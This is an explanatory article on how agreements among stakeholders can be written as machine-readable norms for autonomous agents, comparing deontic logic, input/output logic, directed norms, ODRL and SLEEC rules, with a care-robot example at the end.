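# Writing agreements among stakeholders as machine-readable moral norms for autonomous agents

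## What is a stakeholder agreement for a machine?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its actions without a person directing each one, such as a self-driving car, a care robot, or a smart speaker that decides whether to pass on what it has overheard. In a stakeholder agreement, the people and organisations affected by such an agent's behaviour settle how it should act. Researchers want to write these agreements as explicit rules that a computer can process, so that the agent can apply them in operation and anyone can look up which party asked for what.

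A stakeholder is any person or body that influences what the agent does or bears the effects of it. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, give a long list. Regulators determine what is legal in the place where the agent operates. Manufacturers, shareholders and developers care about liability, and also about reputation, since the product carries the maker's name. Owners and users want a say in how the thing behaves, and so do people who merely share a house or a street with it. Liao and colleagues argue that if any one of these parties decides alone, the result will favour that party and underplay everyone else's interests. That goes for the law too. A company could build a device that reports every offence its user commits, but they doubt that anyone would buy it. (Who deserves a seat at the table, and who speaks for the bystanders, is a harder question than the list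 suggests.)

### The car that people approve of and would not buy

Suppose a self-driving car is about to hit ten pedestrians and can avoid them only by a manoeuvre that kills its passenger. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys that asked US residents about cases like this. In the first, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice the passenger. Asked how to program such cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice saved, and averaged 23% when it saved only one. Respondents still approved, though less strongly, when they imagined a family member in the car with them.

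Respondents answered differently when asked about buying. In the family-member survey, their median stated likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for the casualty-minimising car and 50 for the car that protects its passengers. In another survey, respondents divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that kills the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for use in a car to buy.

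This is a social dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated and each has a reason to opt out. The usual remedy is a law, but the respondents did not want one. Their average agreement with legally enforced sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, and the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a regulation meant to save lives could instead lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to cars that crash less often.

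So no single party's view is enough. Buyers may refuse cars that follow the pedestrians' view, even if a regulator imposes it. Cars that follow the buyers' view expose people on the road to a risk that most buyers themselves think those people should not bear.

The finding rests on stated intentions about hypothetical cars, in scenarios where every outcome is certain. The respondents came from a paid online panel that may not represent the US population. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a public debate and may not last. However, according to the literature review in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Liu and Liu found the same leaning, with participants more willing to use, and to pay extra for, a car that protects its passengers.

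Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, blame the wording of the scenarios. Bonnefon and colleagues always placed the respondent inside the car, although car owners are also pedestrians once they get out. Martin and colleagues told some participants that they were the passenger, and others that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. Each participant then split £50,000 between the two kinds of car. On average, participants told only that they were the passenger gave the self-sacrificing car £10,040 less than its rival, while those told they could be either gave it £30,027 more. A repeat with 300 new participants found differences of £5,973 and £28,360 in the same directions.

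A small change of text produced a very large reversal. The participants had to spend the whole sum, though, so the figures show which car they favoured, not whether they wanted one at all. A further experiment on willingness to buy and to ride found the same shift. A real buyer also knows which seat they are paying for. We can probably learn more from this result about how to ask people for an agreement than about what they will do when buying a car.

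A stakeholder is often a role rather than a person. A contributor to ERCIM News points out that the same individual may walk in the morning, cycle during the day and ride home in an autonomous cab. The contributor expects compromise to be easier over cars than in disputes where people's identities are entrenched.

### Norms and normative systems

The parties to an agreement state what they want as norms. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) starts from a dictionary definition of a norm as "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group". The definition has to be narrower and more explicit for use in a machine, where a norm is a rule that specifies what is required, forbidden or permitted, or what counts as something, usually under a condition. A normative system is the set of norms that one stakeholder supplies, or that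 all of them supply together.

Norms come in three kinds.

- A regulative norm creates an obligation or a prohibition: a device that collects user data should protect its users' privacy.
- A permissive norm grants a permission, often as an exception: a professional who owes clients confidentiality may break it when a client threatens someone's life.
- A constitutive norm makes one fact count as another: a signature under the stated terms counts as a contract.

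Constitutive norms save repetition and connect rules with facts, although they command nothing themselves. Several constitutive norms may define what it takes to be married, and regulative norms can then attach rights and duties to marriage without listing every way of marrying. Liao and colleagues give the example of a smart speaker whose manufacturer is registered in Norway. The law requires companies that do business in Norway to comply with the European data protection regulation. Under a separate norm, registration in Norway counts as doing business there, so the manufacturer must comply.

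A permission is also more than the absence of a prohibition when there are several authorities, because once a higher authority has permitted something, a lower one can no longer forbid it. Liao and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, who made this point in 1986. It matters a good deal when a regulator, a manufacturer and a household all write rules for the same device.

Norms of this sort are defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but give way to an exception or a stronger reason. A clash between two norms is therefore not enough to make a moral dilemma. One norm may call for alerting the police and another for not alerting them, but a permission may create an exception that removes the clash. A moral dilemma exists only when the norms, exceptions included, still yield obligations that the agent cannot all meet. Liao and colleagues distinguish this from what they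 call a normative conflict, in which the parties disagree about what a situation counts as. For example, if one stakeholder regards a remark as blasphemy and another does not, they may disagree about whether to call the police because they describe the case differently.

### Values and preferences

A value is a goal that people think worth pursuing across many situations, such as privacy or benevolence. It motivates action without prescribing any particular act. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) describes a hierarchy with values at the top, general norms below them and concrete design requirements at the bottom. Each lower level exists for the sake of the one above it. Meeting a requirement counts as following the norm, and following the norm counts as serving the value in a given context. For a smart speaker, the value might be privacy, the norm might be to keep recordings no longer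 than needed, and the requirement might be to delete them every night.

Stakeholders can therefore agree on values and still disagree about how a machine should act. Dignum cites work by Schwartz, who found that cultures hold much the same values but rank them differently. In the car case, someone who puts hedonism first will tend to favour protecting the passenger, while someone who puts benevolence first may favour protecting the pedestrians.

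A preference is one party's ranking of the options. It needs no justification and binds nobody else. Norms are also collective. The sociologist Jack Gibbs, whom Boella and colleagues quote, wrote in 1965 that they involve a shared evaluation of how people ought to behave, a shared expectation of how they will behave, and reactions such as sanctions. By this standard, the respondents in the car surveys shared an opinion about which rule is best but did not yet have a norm. They judged the casualty-minimising car to be more moral, but they preferred the protective car for themselves and declined to make the moral judgement binding.

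### Four things the parties can agree on

People who say that stakeholders "agree" may mean that they agree on the rules, on an order of priority among rules or parties, on a procedure for settling conflicts, or on a single decision. Agreement on one of these does not imply agreement on the others.

Suppose the smart speaker has stored a recording that reveals a plan that would endanger many lives. The household, the manufacturer and the police may all accept two rules: the device should protect its users' privacy, and it should report grave dangers to the authorities. (In Liao and colleagues' version, the household supplies both rules itself.) The device can't obey both rules in this case, and neither rule specifies which takes priority. The parties may now disagree, even though they accepted the same rules. The police would put danger before privacy, while the household may fear what else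 the device would report if it were allowed to report this.

In *On the Concept of Legal Order*, the legal philosophers Alchourrón and Bulygin call two norms contradictory when fulfilling one logically excludes fulfilling the other. They hold that logic can expose such a contradiction but cannot resolve it. To resolve it, the parties need an order of priority, which they may not have. For this reason, Liao and colleagues decline to fix a ranking of stakeholders in advance. They compare the parties to sovereign countries, none of which stands above the others in international law.

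Parties who cannot agree on a ranking might still agree on a procedure, such as a vote, an arbiter or a lottery. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) examines the use of a lottery in autonomous cars. Many people accept in principle that a car may sacrifice its passenger, but will not buy one that is certain to sacrifice them. A car that chose at random would leave its passenger some chance. Dignum also lists random choice among the ways to design a decision, but she sees it as a drawback that nobody is then, in her terms, accountable or responsible for the outcome. Two parties could easily accept the odds and still disagree about this lack of accountability and responsibility.

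Stakeholders can agree on a single decision without agreeing on anything else. Liao and colleagues imagine a smart building that runs a hospital, detects smoke, and can sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses' station. If every stakeholder's norms call for the alarm, the building sounds it, even if the regulator is thinking of the fire code and the manufacturer of a lawsuit. Such an agreement is easy to reach, but it gives no guidance for the next case, where the same reasons may support different actions.

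### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

How an agreement is given to a machine depends on how much moral reasoning the machine does itself. The philosopher James Moor drew the standard distinction in 2006. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers have constrained it, as when a cash machine pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent works out for itself what is right or wrong. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, in Philosophy Now, describes the explicit kind as acting from ethics and not merely in accordance with it. His scheme has two further classes: machines whose actions have ethical consequences, and full ethical agents, which would be comparable to human moral decision-makers.

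A stakeholder agreement can serve either an implicit or an explicit agent. In the extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues describe a component that acts as an "external labeler". The agent generates its options, such as alerting the authorities, alerting the household or doing nothing. The component labels them according to the stakeholders' norms, and the agent chooses among the acceptable ones by its usual methods. Such an agent needs no moral reasoning and counts as implicit. If the agent does its own moral reasoning, the component can feed advice into that reasoning, and the agent remains explicit.

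Labelling from outside keeps the norms in one place where the parties can inspect them, but it requires the stakeholders to predict the sensitive situations. Liao and colleagues accept this and observe that legislators face the same problem and amend the law when a new danger appears. An explicit agent might handle an unpredicted case better, but it might also reason its way to something the parties never agreed to. Liao and colleagues think that certain sensitive situations should not be left entirely to some agents' own judgement.

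Even if the stakeholders can foresee the situations an agent will face, Liao and colleagues argue against working out all the answers before it goes into service, because the stakeholders may change during its lifetime. Keeping each stakeholder's norms separate lets engineers add or remove a party and trace which party supported which decision, which they can't do with a finished table of answers. Dignum describes an alternative that requires even less of the agent than such a table. On a smart highway, the road infrastructure controls the vehicles, with the aim that no vehicle ever faces a dilemma.

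### Where the idea comes from

Treating a code of rules as a formal object comes from legal philosophy. In *Normative Systems* (1971), Alchourrón and Bulygin defined a normative system as a body of sentences whose consequences connect at least one case (a type of situation) with a solution (a verdict on what to do). This definition makes it possible to describe a code's defects precisely. In the legal philosopher Jorge Luis Rodríguez's restatement, a code has a gap when it provides no solution for some case. Alchourrón and Bulygin's 1976 article on legal order adds that legislators who enact a norm also enact whatever follows from it, alone or together with the norms already in force. Anyone who merges the rules of several stakeholders therefore has to deal with cases that no party covered and consequences that no party intended.

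In computer science, Meyer and Wieringa complained in 1993 that system specifications mostly ruled out illegal behaviour by definition, and so could not state what should happen when it occurred. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, offered a way to state this. Boella and colleagues applied the idea to multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots interact. They held a symposium on the subject in 2005. Their definition of the field a year later required that agents be able to decide whether to follow the norms, and that the system specify how far agents may change those norms. Machine ethics took shape in the same decade, often with the aim of building a machine that follows a single ideal principle or set of principles. The Jiminy advisor, which builds arguments from stakeholders' norms, brings these lines of work together. Liao and colleagues claim that it is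 the first computational model to combine the ethical views of several stakeholders. Separate work in software engineering produced SLEEC rules, a small language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements.

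## In what languages can agreed norms be written?

Stakeholders who have agreed on a norm must still write it in some notation, and every notation leaves out some part of what people can agree on. The following norm, constructed for this comparison, contains most of the parts that cause trouble:

> A device that records a visitor must tell the visitor within one minute, unless it is answering an alarm; if it fails to do so, it must delete the recording.

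The norm has a condition (the device is recording a visitor), an exception, a deadline and a direction, since somebody owes the duty to the visitor. It also has a second duty that arises only if someone breaches the first, which logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation.

The English sentence leaves open whether the device must delete the recording if it was responding to an alarm and told nobody. It also leaves open what happens if the alarm starts halfway through the minute, and who is responsible if the device neither tells anyone nor deletes the recording. Some of the languages below require the parties to decide such questions, but these languages do not all require the same decision.

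### Tables of situations and decisions

The simplest notation is a table that matches situations with decisions. Each row is a simple norm. Liao and colleagues suggest that an engineer could give each stakeholder a table to fill in, or collect the entries through a website that presents one dilemma at a time. The constructed norm needs four rows, all about a device that is recording a visitor.

| Answering an alarm? | Minute over? | Visitor told in time? | Decision |
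|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | not yet | tell the visitor |
| no | yes | no | delete the recording |
| yes | either | no | no duty |
| either | either | yes | no further duty |

A lay party can check this table line by line. It also settles the first open question, because the third row imposes no duty to delete. But the table contains only verdicts, so the second row looks the same whether deletion makes up for a breach or is the other acceptable option. A manufacturer could therefore comply by building a device that never tells anyone and always deletes.

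Tables also grow quickly. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 combinations, and Liao and colleagues accept that the number of situations has to stay small. They describe a refinement, often credited to the legal philosopher Alf Ross, that splits the table in two. One table contains constitutive norms, which list the features of each situation, and the other contains regulative norms, which assign decisions to features. Permissive norms can go into another table of exceptions. A logical formula is even more compact, since one line with an "or" can replace several rows.

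### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that Op means "it ought to be that p". Liao and colleagues give the best-known version, standard deontic logic, which has two axioms beyond the truths of ordinary logic:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

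Two rules of inference complete it. One may infer q from p and p → q, and Op from any theorem p. Prohibition and permission need no separate symbols, because "p is forbidden" can be written as O¬p and "p is permitted" as ¬O¬p.

Let r stand for "the device records a visitor", a for "it is answering an alarm", t for "it tells the visitor within one minute" and x for "it deletes the recording". The constructed norm becomes two formulas:

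- (r ∧ ¬a) → Ot
- (r ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬t) → Ox

The formalization causes no problems so far. If the device records, detects no alarm and stays silent, both Ot and Ox follow. The breach is the mixed formula ¬t ∧ Ot, which combines a fact with an obligation to the contrary.

The trouble starts with one more reasonable clause. Suppose the household's insurer asks that a device which has told the visitor keep the recording as evidence. In the case where the device is recording and there is no alarm, we now have four statements:

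1. The device ought to tell the visitor: Ot.
2. It ought to be that, if the device tells, it does not delete: O(t → ¬x).
3. If the device does not tell, it ought to delete: ¬t → Ox.
4. The device does not tell: ¬t.

Axiom K turns the second statement into Ot → O¬x, which together with the first gives O¬x. The third and fourth give Ox. So the device both ought to delete and ought not to delete, which axiom D rules out. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Yet the four English sentences are consistent. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published this puzzle in 1963. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he stays at home.

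Moving the operator does not help. If we write the second statement as t → O¬x, it follows from the fourth alone, because a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. The insurer's clause then adds nothing. If we write the third as O(¬t → x), it follows from the first, so the deletion clause adds nothing either. The opposite clause, O(¬t → ¬x), also follows from the first. The English sentences are consistent and independent of one another, and no direct translation into this logic preserves both properties.

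Liao and colleagues mention a related puzzle, the gentle murder, in which a person should not kill, but if he kills, he should do it gently. A device version would be "do not publish the recording, but if you publish it, publish it blurred". Publishing it blurred entails publishing it, so once the device is about to publish, the logic yields a duty to publish. Ross's paradox arises even when no norm is broken. "You ought to post the letter" entails "you ought to post it or burn it", because posting it makes the "or" statement true. According to Liao and colleagues, logicians usually attribute such results to the logic's simplifications, and in Ross's case to the way ordinary language uses "or".

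Axiom D is a handicap for agreements among several parties. If a regulator's norm yields Op and a manufacturer's yields O¬p, the logic treats the disagreement as a contradiction, although the parties need to be able to describe it. Many later logics drop the axiom for this reason. Exceptions are also difficult because they have to go into the "if" part of the formula, so a stakeholder who thinks of a new one must rewrite somebody else's norm. The operator O has no place for a time or a person, so the deadline is part of what the letter t stands for, and the visitor appears only in the English gloss.

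### Conditional rules

Input/output logic starts from the distinction between a norm and an obligation. A norm, such as "if the device records, it must tell", is a rule that takes facts as input and produces obligations as output. The rule itself is neither true nor false. Liao and colleagues credit David Makinson with articulating the distinction in 1999, and Makinson and Leendert van der Torre with developing it formally a year later.

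A norm is a pair (condition, conclusion), with no O anywhere. The constructed norm and the insurer's clause become three pairs:

- (r ∧ ¬a, t)
- (r ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬t, x)
- (t, ¬x)

If G is the set of pairs and A is the set of facts, the basic operation is out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))), where Cn(X) is everything that follows logically from X. The operation derives all the consequences of the facts, collects the conclusions of every rule whose condition is among them, and then derives the consequences of those conclusions. A stronger version feeds the conclusions back in as input for further rules.

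While the minute is running, the facts are r and ¬a. Only the rule about telling applies, so the output is t. With feedback, t also triggers the insurer's rule, so the device must tell and keep the recording. Once the minute is over, the facts are r, ¬a and ¬t. The first two rules apply, and with feedback the insurer's rule does too, so x and ¬x conflict again.

Makinson and van der Torre remedy this with a constraint that uses only the largest subsets of the rules whose output is consistent with the facts. Any subset that contains the rule about telling produces t, which contradicts the fact ¬t, so that rule is excluded. The deletion rule and the insurer's rule remain and together yield only x, which means the device must delete. The unconstrained output still contains t, so an auditor can detect the breach by comparing that output with the facts. Liao and colleagues say that the breached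 obligation keeps its force but can no longer be a cue for immediate action.

Liao and colleagues' own notation for stakeholders' norms is of the same kind. A norm has the form φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ φ and is marked with its type (regulative, constitutive or permissive) and the stakeholder who supplied it. The exception can therefore be a separate permissive norm, "answering an alarm ⇒ need not tell", which the fire service might supply without anyone having to edit the household's rule. Liao and colleagues concede that a few cases need explicit operators, for instance when one permission gives rise to another, but consider them rare.

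The logic still does not represent time, so a person or program has to watch the clock and add ¬t to the facts when the minute ends. It also does not represent who owes the duty to whom. The stakeholder mark records who wrote the norm, who may not be the party who owes the duty or the party who can claim it.

### Directed norms and the ocean observatory

In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh treats every norm as directed from one party to another. Each norm has five parts: a subject, on whom it falls; an object, towards whom it holds; a context, the organisation within which it arises; an antecedent, which brings it into force; and a consequent, which satisfies it. There are five types of norm: commitment, authorisation, prohibition, sanction and power. In his 2025 lecture slides, *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, Singh calls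 the subject the expectee and the object the expecter.

The constructed norm becomes a pair of commitments, with C for commitment and vio for violation:

- c₁ = C(household, visitor, platform, recording and no alarm, visitor told within one minute)
- c₂ = C(household, visitor, platform, vio(c₁), recording deleted)

The parties had to decide two things that the English sentence left open. First, they had to choose a subject, which must be what Singh calls a principal (a person or an organisation), because in his scheme a software agent only acts for a principal. Here the household owes the duty, but the manufacturer could equally have taken it on. Second, they had to name the context, which in this version is the online service where the device is registered. The visitor can complain to that service.

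Each norm has a life cycle. When a commitment ends, for instance through a time-out, it counts as violated if its antecedent is true and its consequent is false. If the device is answering an alarm when the minute ends and has told nobody, the antecedent of c₁ is false, so c₁ lapses without violation, c₂ never comes into force, and the recording is kept.

Because a commitment is directed, the party to whom it is owed may release the other side from it or assign the benefit to someone else, and the party who owes it may delegate it. For example, the visitor can end the duty to inform them by saying "don't bother telling me". Standard deontic logic does not represent the party to whom a duty is owed, so no one can waive it.

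Singh developed the scheme for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project to study the world's oceans. He expected it to have thousands of stakeholders, tens of thousands of instruments such as underwater gliders and buoys, and perhaps millions of datasets. The project would own few of the instruments. Laboratories, universities, teachers and enthusiasts would lend their own to one another, and none would have authority over the others. He reports that people at the time settled such matters "by phone call".

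In one of his scenarios, a researcher shares a salinity sensor in Chesapeake Bay with a group of enthusiasts. After an oil spill, she takes the sensor back for other researchers but lets the enthusiasts keep reading its data. Under the organisation's norms, an owner may contribute an instrument and may withdraw it when nobody is using it. A user may not share it with outsiders and risks expulsion for doing so.

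The distinction between power and authorisation comes from the same setting. A system administrator can admit a new member simply by creating an account, but is forbidden to do so without approval from the membership department. If the administrator goes ahead anyway, the account works, though the organisation may later revoke it. A language with a single notion of "may" cannot describe that state of affairs. (Deontic logics often can't either.)

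No list of exceptions was complete. In another scenario, a researcher breaks an agreement by telling the press about a harmful algae bloom, and the sanctioning process absolves her because public health was at stake. Singh built a prototype and demonstrated it on use cases from the project. This shows that the notation can describe realistic arrangements, but not how well it would work over thirty years of use.

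### ODRL and other policy languages

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is the closest thing to an official standard. It began in 2001 as a way to state what buyers may do with digital content, and mobile-phone makers adopted an early version for copy protection. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, made version 2.2 a recommendation in February 2018. This version covers permissions, prohibitions and obligations concerning an asset. Each rule can name the party who issues it and the party who receives it, and can include constraints made of a left operand, an operator and a right operand.

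In simplified form, the constructed norm might look like this:

```
obligation
  assigner:    visitor
  assignee:    household
  action:      inform
  target:      recording
  constraint:  elapsedTime     lteq  one minute
  constraint:  answeringAlarm  eq    false
  consequence:
    action:    delete
```

The vocabulary already contains "inform", "delete" and "elapsedTime", but "answeringAlarm" has to come from a profile, an extension that a community writes for its own field.

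The meaning of this text is uncertain in several places. It does not state when the elapsed time starts. The ODRL specification counts a duty as fulfilled only if its constraints hold and the action has taken place. On a literal reading, an alarm would therefore leave the duty unfulfilled instead of cancelling it, and the household would have to delete the recording. The specification also adds the consequence to the original duty, so a household that missed the deadline must delete the recording and still tell the visitor. In input/output logic, the household would only have to delete the recording.

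Roshankish and Fornara, in *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms*, attribute this kind of problem to ODRL's lack of a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each expression means. They argue that a program cannot check compliance with an ODRL policy without one. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, 2026), the report of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, calls ODRL semi-formal. Even the requirement that a policy contain at least one rule appears in the specification's English text but not in its machine-readable part. A W3C community group began work on a formal semantics in 2021 but had not finished it by the time of the seminar.

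Because ODRL lacks a formal semantics, researchers have translated an extended version of it into languages that have one, or designed new languages. Roshankish and Fornara use T-Norm, whose rules have the form ON … THEN … ELSE. One of their examples is based on a Milan traffic rule that anyone who enters the restricted zone between 7:30 and 19:30 must pay five euros before midnight. When a car enters, the first ON clause computes the deadline and creates an obligation. The second waits for a payment. If the payment comes before the deadline, the program records that the driver has fulfilled the obligation. Otherwise, the ELSE branch records a violation.

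The recording norm fits this pattern well. When recording starts, the program sets a deadline one minute ahead, and the ELSE branch marks the breach. The duty to delete would then need a separate norm.

Languages similar to T-Norm include KAoS, Rei, Protune and OWL-POLAR, as well as LegalRuleML, a standard for exchanging legal rules. Roshankish and Fornara complain that papers on such languages usually present a few examples without stating which types of norm the language can and cannot express. Parties who choose a language from its published examples may therefore discover too late that it cannot express deadlines.

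### SLEEC rules

The SLEEC language has a much smaller grammar and is meant to stay close to English. A specification first declares events, which happen at a moment, and measures, which the agent can read off, such as a yes-or-no value, a number or a position on a scale. The rules follow. In outline:

```
rule      =  name  when event [and condition]
             then response
             { unless condition [then response] }

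response  =  event [within time [otherwise response]]
          |  not event within time
```

Square brackets enclose optional parts, and curly brackets enclose parts that may occur any number of times. The "unless" part is the defeater. On its own it cancels the response, and with a "then" it replaces it. The constructed norm takes one rule:

```
R1  when RecordingStarted
    then VisitorTold within 1 minutes
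         otherwise RecordingDeleted
    unless {answeringAlarm}
```

The defeater here cancels the whole response, including deletion, so a device that was answering an alarm may keep its recording. If the parties want it deleted in that case too, they can extend the last line to "unless {answeringAlarm} then RecordingDeleted". The two versions differ by two words, and a layperson can probably see which one they agreed to. The alarm that starts halfway through the minute is harder to interpret, because a reader has to know when the program reads the measure, and the rule's wording doesn't show that.

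SLEEC rules do not represent the parties. "VisitorTold" is only the name of an event, and renaming it "Event17" would not change how the rules work. The language has no separate permissive or constitutive norms. A permission exists only as a defeater, and whoever connects the events to the sensors decides what counts as a visitor. These limits keep the rules simple enough to check automatically, which engineers have tried on rules for care robots.

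### What each language expresses, and at what cost

| Language | Condition | Exception | Deadline | Who owes whom | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | yes | as a row | as a column | no | as a row, not marked as a breach |
| Standard deontic logic | yes | only inside the condition | no | no | contradiction in cases like Chisholm's |
| Input/output rules | yes | inside the condition; in Liao and colleagues' version also as a permissive norm | no | no | yes, with the constraint |
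| Singh's directed norms | yes | inside the antecedent | yes | yes | yes, as a second norm |
| ODRL 2.2 | yes | uncertain | yes, but the start of the clock is unclear | partly: issuer and recipient of the rule | yes, added to the original duty |
| SLEEC | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, through "otherwise" |

No row is complete without qualification. Singh's scheme comes nearest, and lacks only a way to add an exception without editing the norm.

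Reasoning in more expressive languages takes more computation. Looking up a row in a table takes almost no time. Deciding whether a set of formulas in standard deontic logic is consistent is PSPACE-complete, and every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the formulas. The constraint in input/output logic requires a search among subsets of the rules, and thirty rules have more than a billion subsets, although a good program will not try them all. If a language allows unrestricted use of phrases like "every visitor" and "some recording", no program can decide consistency in every case. Designers therefore restrict their languages. OWL 2, the web language in which T-Norm describes events, has restricted versions for which the main reasoning tasks take only polynomial time.

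These are worst cases. A system that merges the norms of many stakeholders could run into them, but a household device with a dozen norms is unlikely to. For a small set of norms, the bigger problem is probably that the parties cannot read what they have signed.

In the report by De Vos and colleagues, three researchers disagree on how to deal with this. Ken Satoh, who writes legal and ethical rules as logic programs, says that both domain experts and system developers struggle to understand them fully. He proposes that a large language model translate rules from natural language into logic and translate the results back. Antoine Zimmermann agrees that such models can help with translation but warns that they misinterpret, approximate and make things up, and he wants agents to receive policies in a formal, unambiguous form. Victor Charpenay would instead have people become fluent in formal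 languages with the help of better interfaces.

Satoh's proposal makes an agreement easier to read, but the parties would be approving the model's English while the device followed the logic program. If the two differ, the device will not do what the parties agreed to. A small language such as SLEEC avoids that gap but leaves things out. None of the three positions includes a test of whether lay readers understand the result, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement for now.

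### What the Dagstuhl seminar found missing

Nicoletta Fornara, who co-chairs the W3C's community group on ODRL, says that completing the language's formal semantics is an important challenge. The seminar's working group on policy languages discussed the same gap and considered pairing ODRL with SHACL, another W3C language, which checks whether data have the required form. A limit of ten hours' use, for example, can become a test on the field in which a system records usage time. But ODRL uses the abstract term "metered time", each system has its own name for that field, and there is not yet a general method of matching the two. For the recording device, someone would also have to match "answering an alarm" to the device's own name for it.

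Simon Steyskal of Siemens also notes that current policy languages handle complex constraints of time and context poorly and lack mechanisms for resolving conflicts between the policies of several stakeholders. The lack of conflict resolution matters more here. ODRL lets the author of a policy state that permissions override prohibitions, or the reverse, but a blanket preference is crude when the conflicting rules come from a regulator and a household.

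Other participants doubt that better notation is enough. Julian Padget and Harko Verhagen long believed that norms were the right technology for capturing human requirements. They have concluded that norms are precise but brittle, hard to write and harder to maintain, and now want explicit values to guide how people write and revise norms. Timotheus Kampik, of the software company SAP, observes that businesses already use rule engines to enforce norms, but people still have to handle exceptions, deliberate violations and changes.

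The working group on policy languages adds that no notation removes the need to interpret the law. Legal texts are ambiguous and depend on context, so two competent translators may produce different formal versions. De Vos and colleagues raise the possibility that a legislature might one day publish the machine-readable version as an annex to the statute. The annex would then share the law's authority, and passing its test would amount to official recognition of compliance. It would still be the legislature's interpretation of its own words, but everyone would use the same interpretation.

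Standards bodies have begun to take up the subject for software agents. The W3C's *Autonomous Agents on the Web (WebAgents) Community Group* (2026) lists policies, norms and accountability as one topic in its outline of the group's work on interoperability, alongside identification and security.

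## How are principles turned into checked rules?

A language such as SLEEC gives the parties a notation, but they still have to decide what to write in it. Published guidelines for AI mostly name principles such as autonomy, privacy and beneficence (doing good to the user), which a robot can neither sense nor perform. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process for turning such principles into agent behaviour. The developers list what the agent can do, write rules with the stakeholders, check the rules for faults, build the agent to follow them, and verify the design. The parties work out their agreement in the first three stages.

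The running example is ALMI, a care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments who live at home. Potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona helped choose two tasks for the prototype. The robot helps someone cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls for help after a fall or a fire.

### From autonomy to a sensor reading

The list of capabilities comes first because it determines which principles matter. A camera that can recognise a fall also films the user and any visitors, so it raises privacy questions. Principles can also show that new capabilities are needed. If the robot can notice that someone is unwell, a duty of care suggests that it should also be able to fetch help, so the developers may have to add a communication channel. In ALMI, for example, beneficence and autonomy led to a timer that announces meal times, a check on whether the user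 is busy, and an option to remind the user later.

The stakeholders then look for a concrete proxy for the principle. For autonomy they chose assent, so the robot checks whether the user agrees before it calls for help. The proxy has to match a capability, in this case a yes-or-no measure called humanAssents. These steps narrow autonomy from control over one's own life to agreement with a particular phone call, and then to how the robot's software interprets the user's answer.

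Once they have a proxy, the stakeholders can write a rule and look for circumstances in which following it would do harm. Each such circumstance can become a defeater, the "unless" part of the rule. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare robot whose basic rule is to open the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, opening them would take away the user's privacy, so a defeater has the robot keep them closed and explain why. The refusal might badly upset the user, so another defeater has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

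The order of the defeaters matters because, according to Calinescu and colleagues, the outermost one decides when several apply. Here that is the one about distress. Reading "unless" as a plain "or" loses this order, and *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* criticises earlier formalisations for doing so. Let p stand for "the robot opens the curtains", q for "the user is undressed" and r for "the user is highly distressed". The rule with both defeaters could then become p ∨ q ∨ r or (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), which are not equivalent, and neither is right. If the user is undressed and calm and the curtains stay closed, the second formula is false, so the robot is in breach even though it acted as everyone wanted. If the user is undressed and distressed and the curtains stay closed, the first formula is true, so the robot counts as compliant even though it ignored the last defeater. Nesting the clauses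 fixes this, because each defeater then acts on everything before it.

Stakeholders still seem to like the word. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) developed the language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. These stakeholders strongly preferred the word to alternatives such as "if, then, else" and found that it made rules with several defeaters easier to read.

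### Three rules for the care robot

Calinescu and colleagues write three rules for ALMI in SLEEC. In plain English they come to this:

| Rule | When | The robot must | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | it is time for a meal | tell the user within 10 minutes | the user is busy; then it reminds them later |
| R2 | the smoke alarm sounds | call for help within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| R3 | it finds a person on the floor (the event HumanOnFloor) | call for help within 4 minutes | the person does not assent; then it may not call for 4 minutes |

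Under R1, the agent reminds a forgetful user to eat without interrupting them. R2 covers fires. Under R3, the agent calls for help after a fall but respects the wishes of a user who does not want an ambulance crew at home. Each rule looks reasonable, and stakeholders could easily approve all three.

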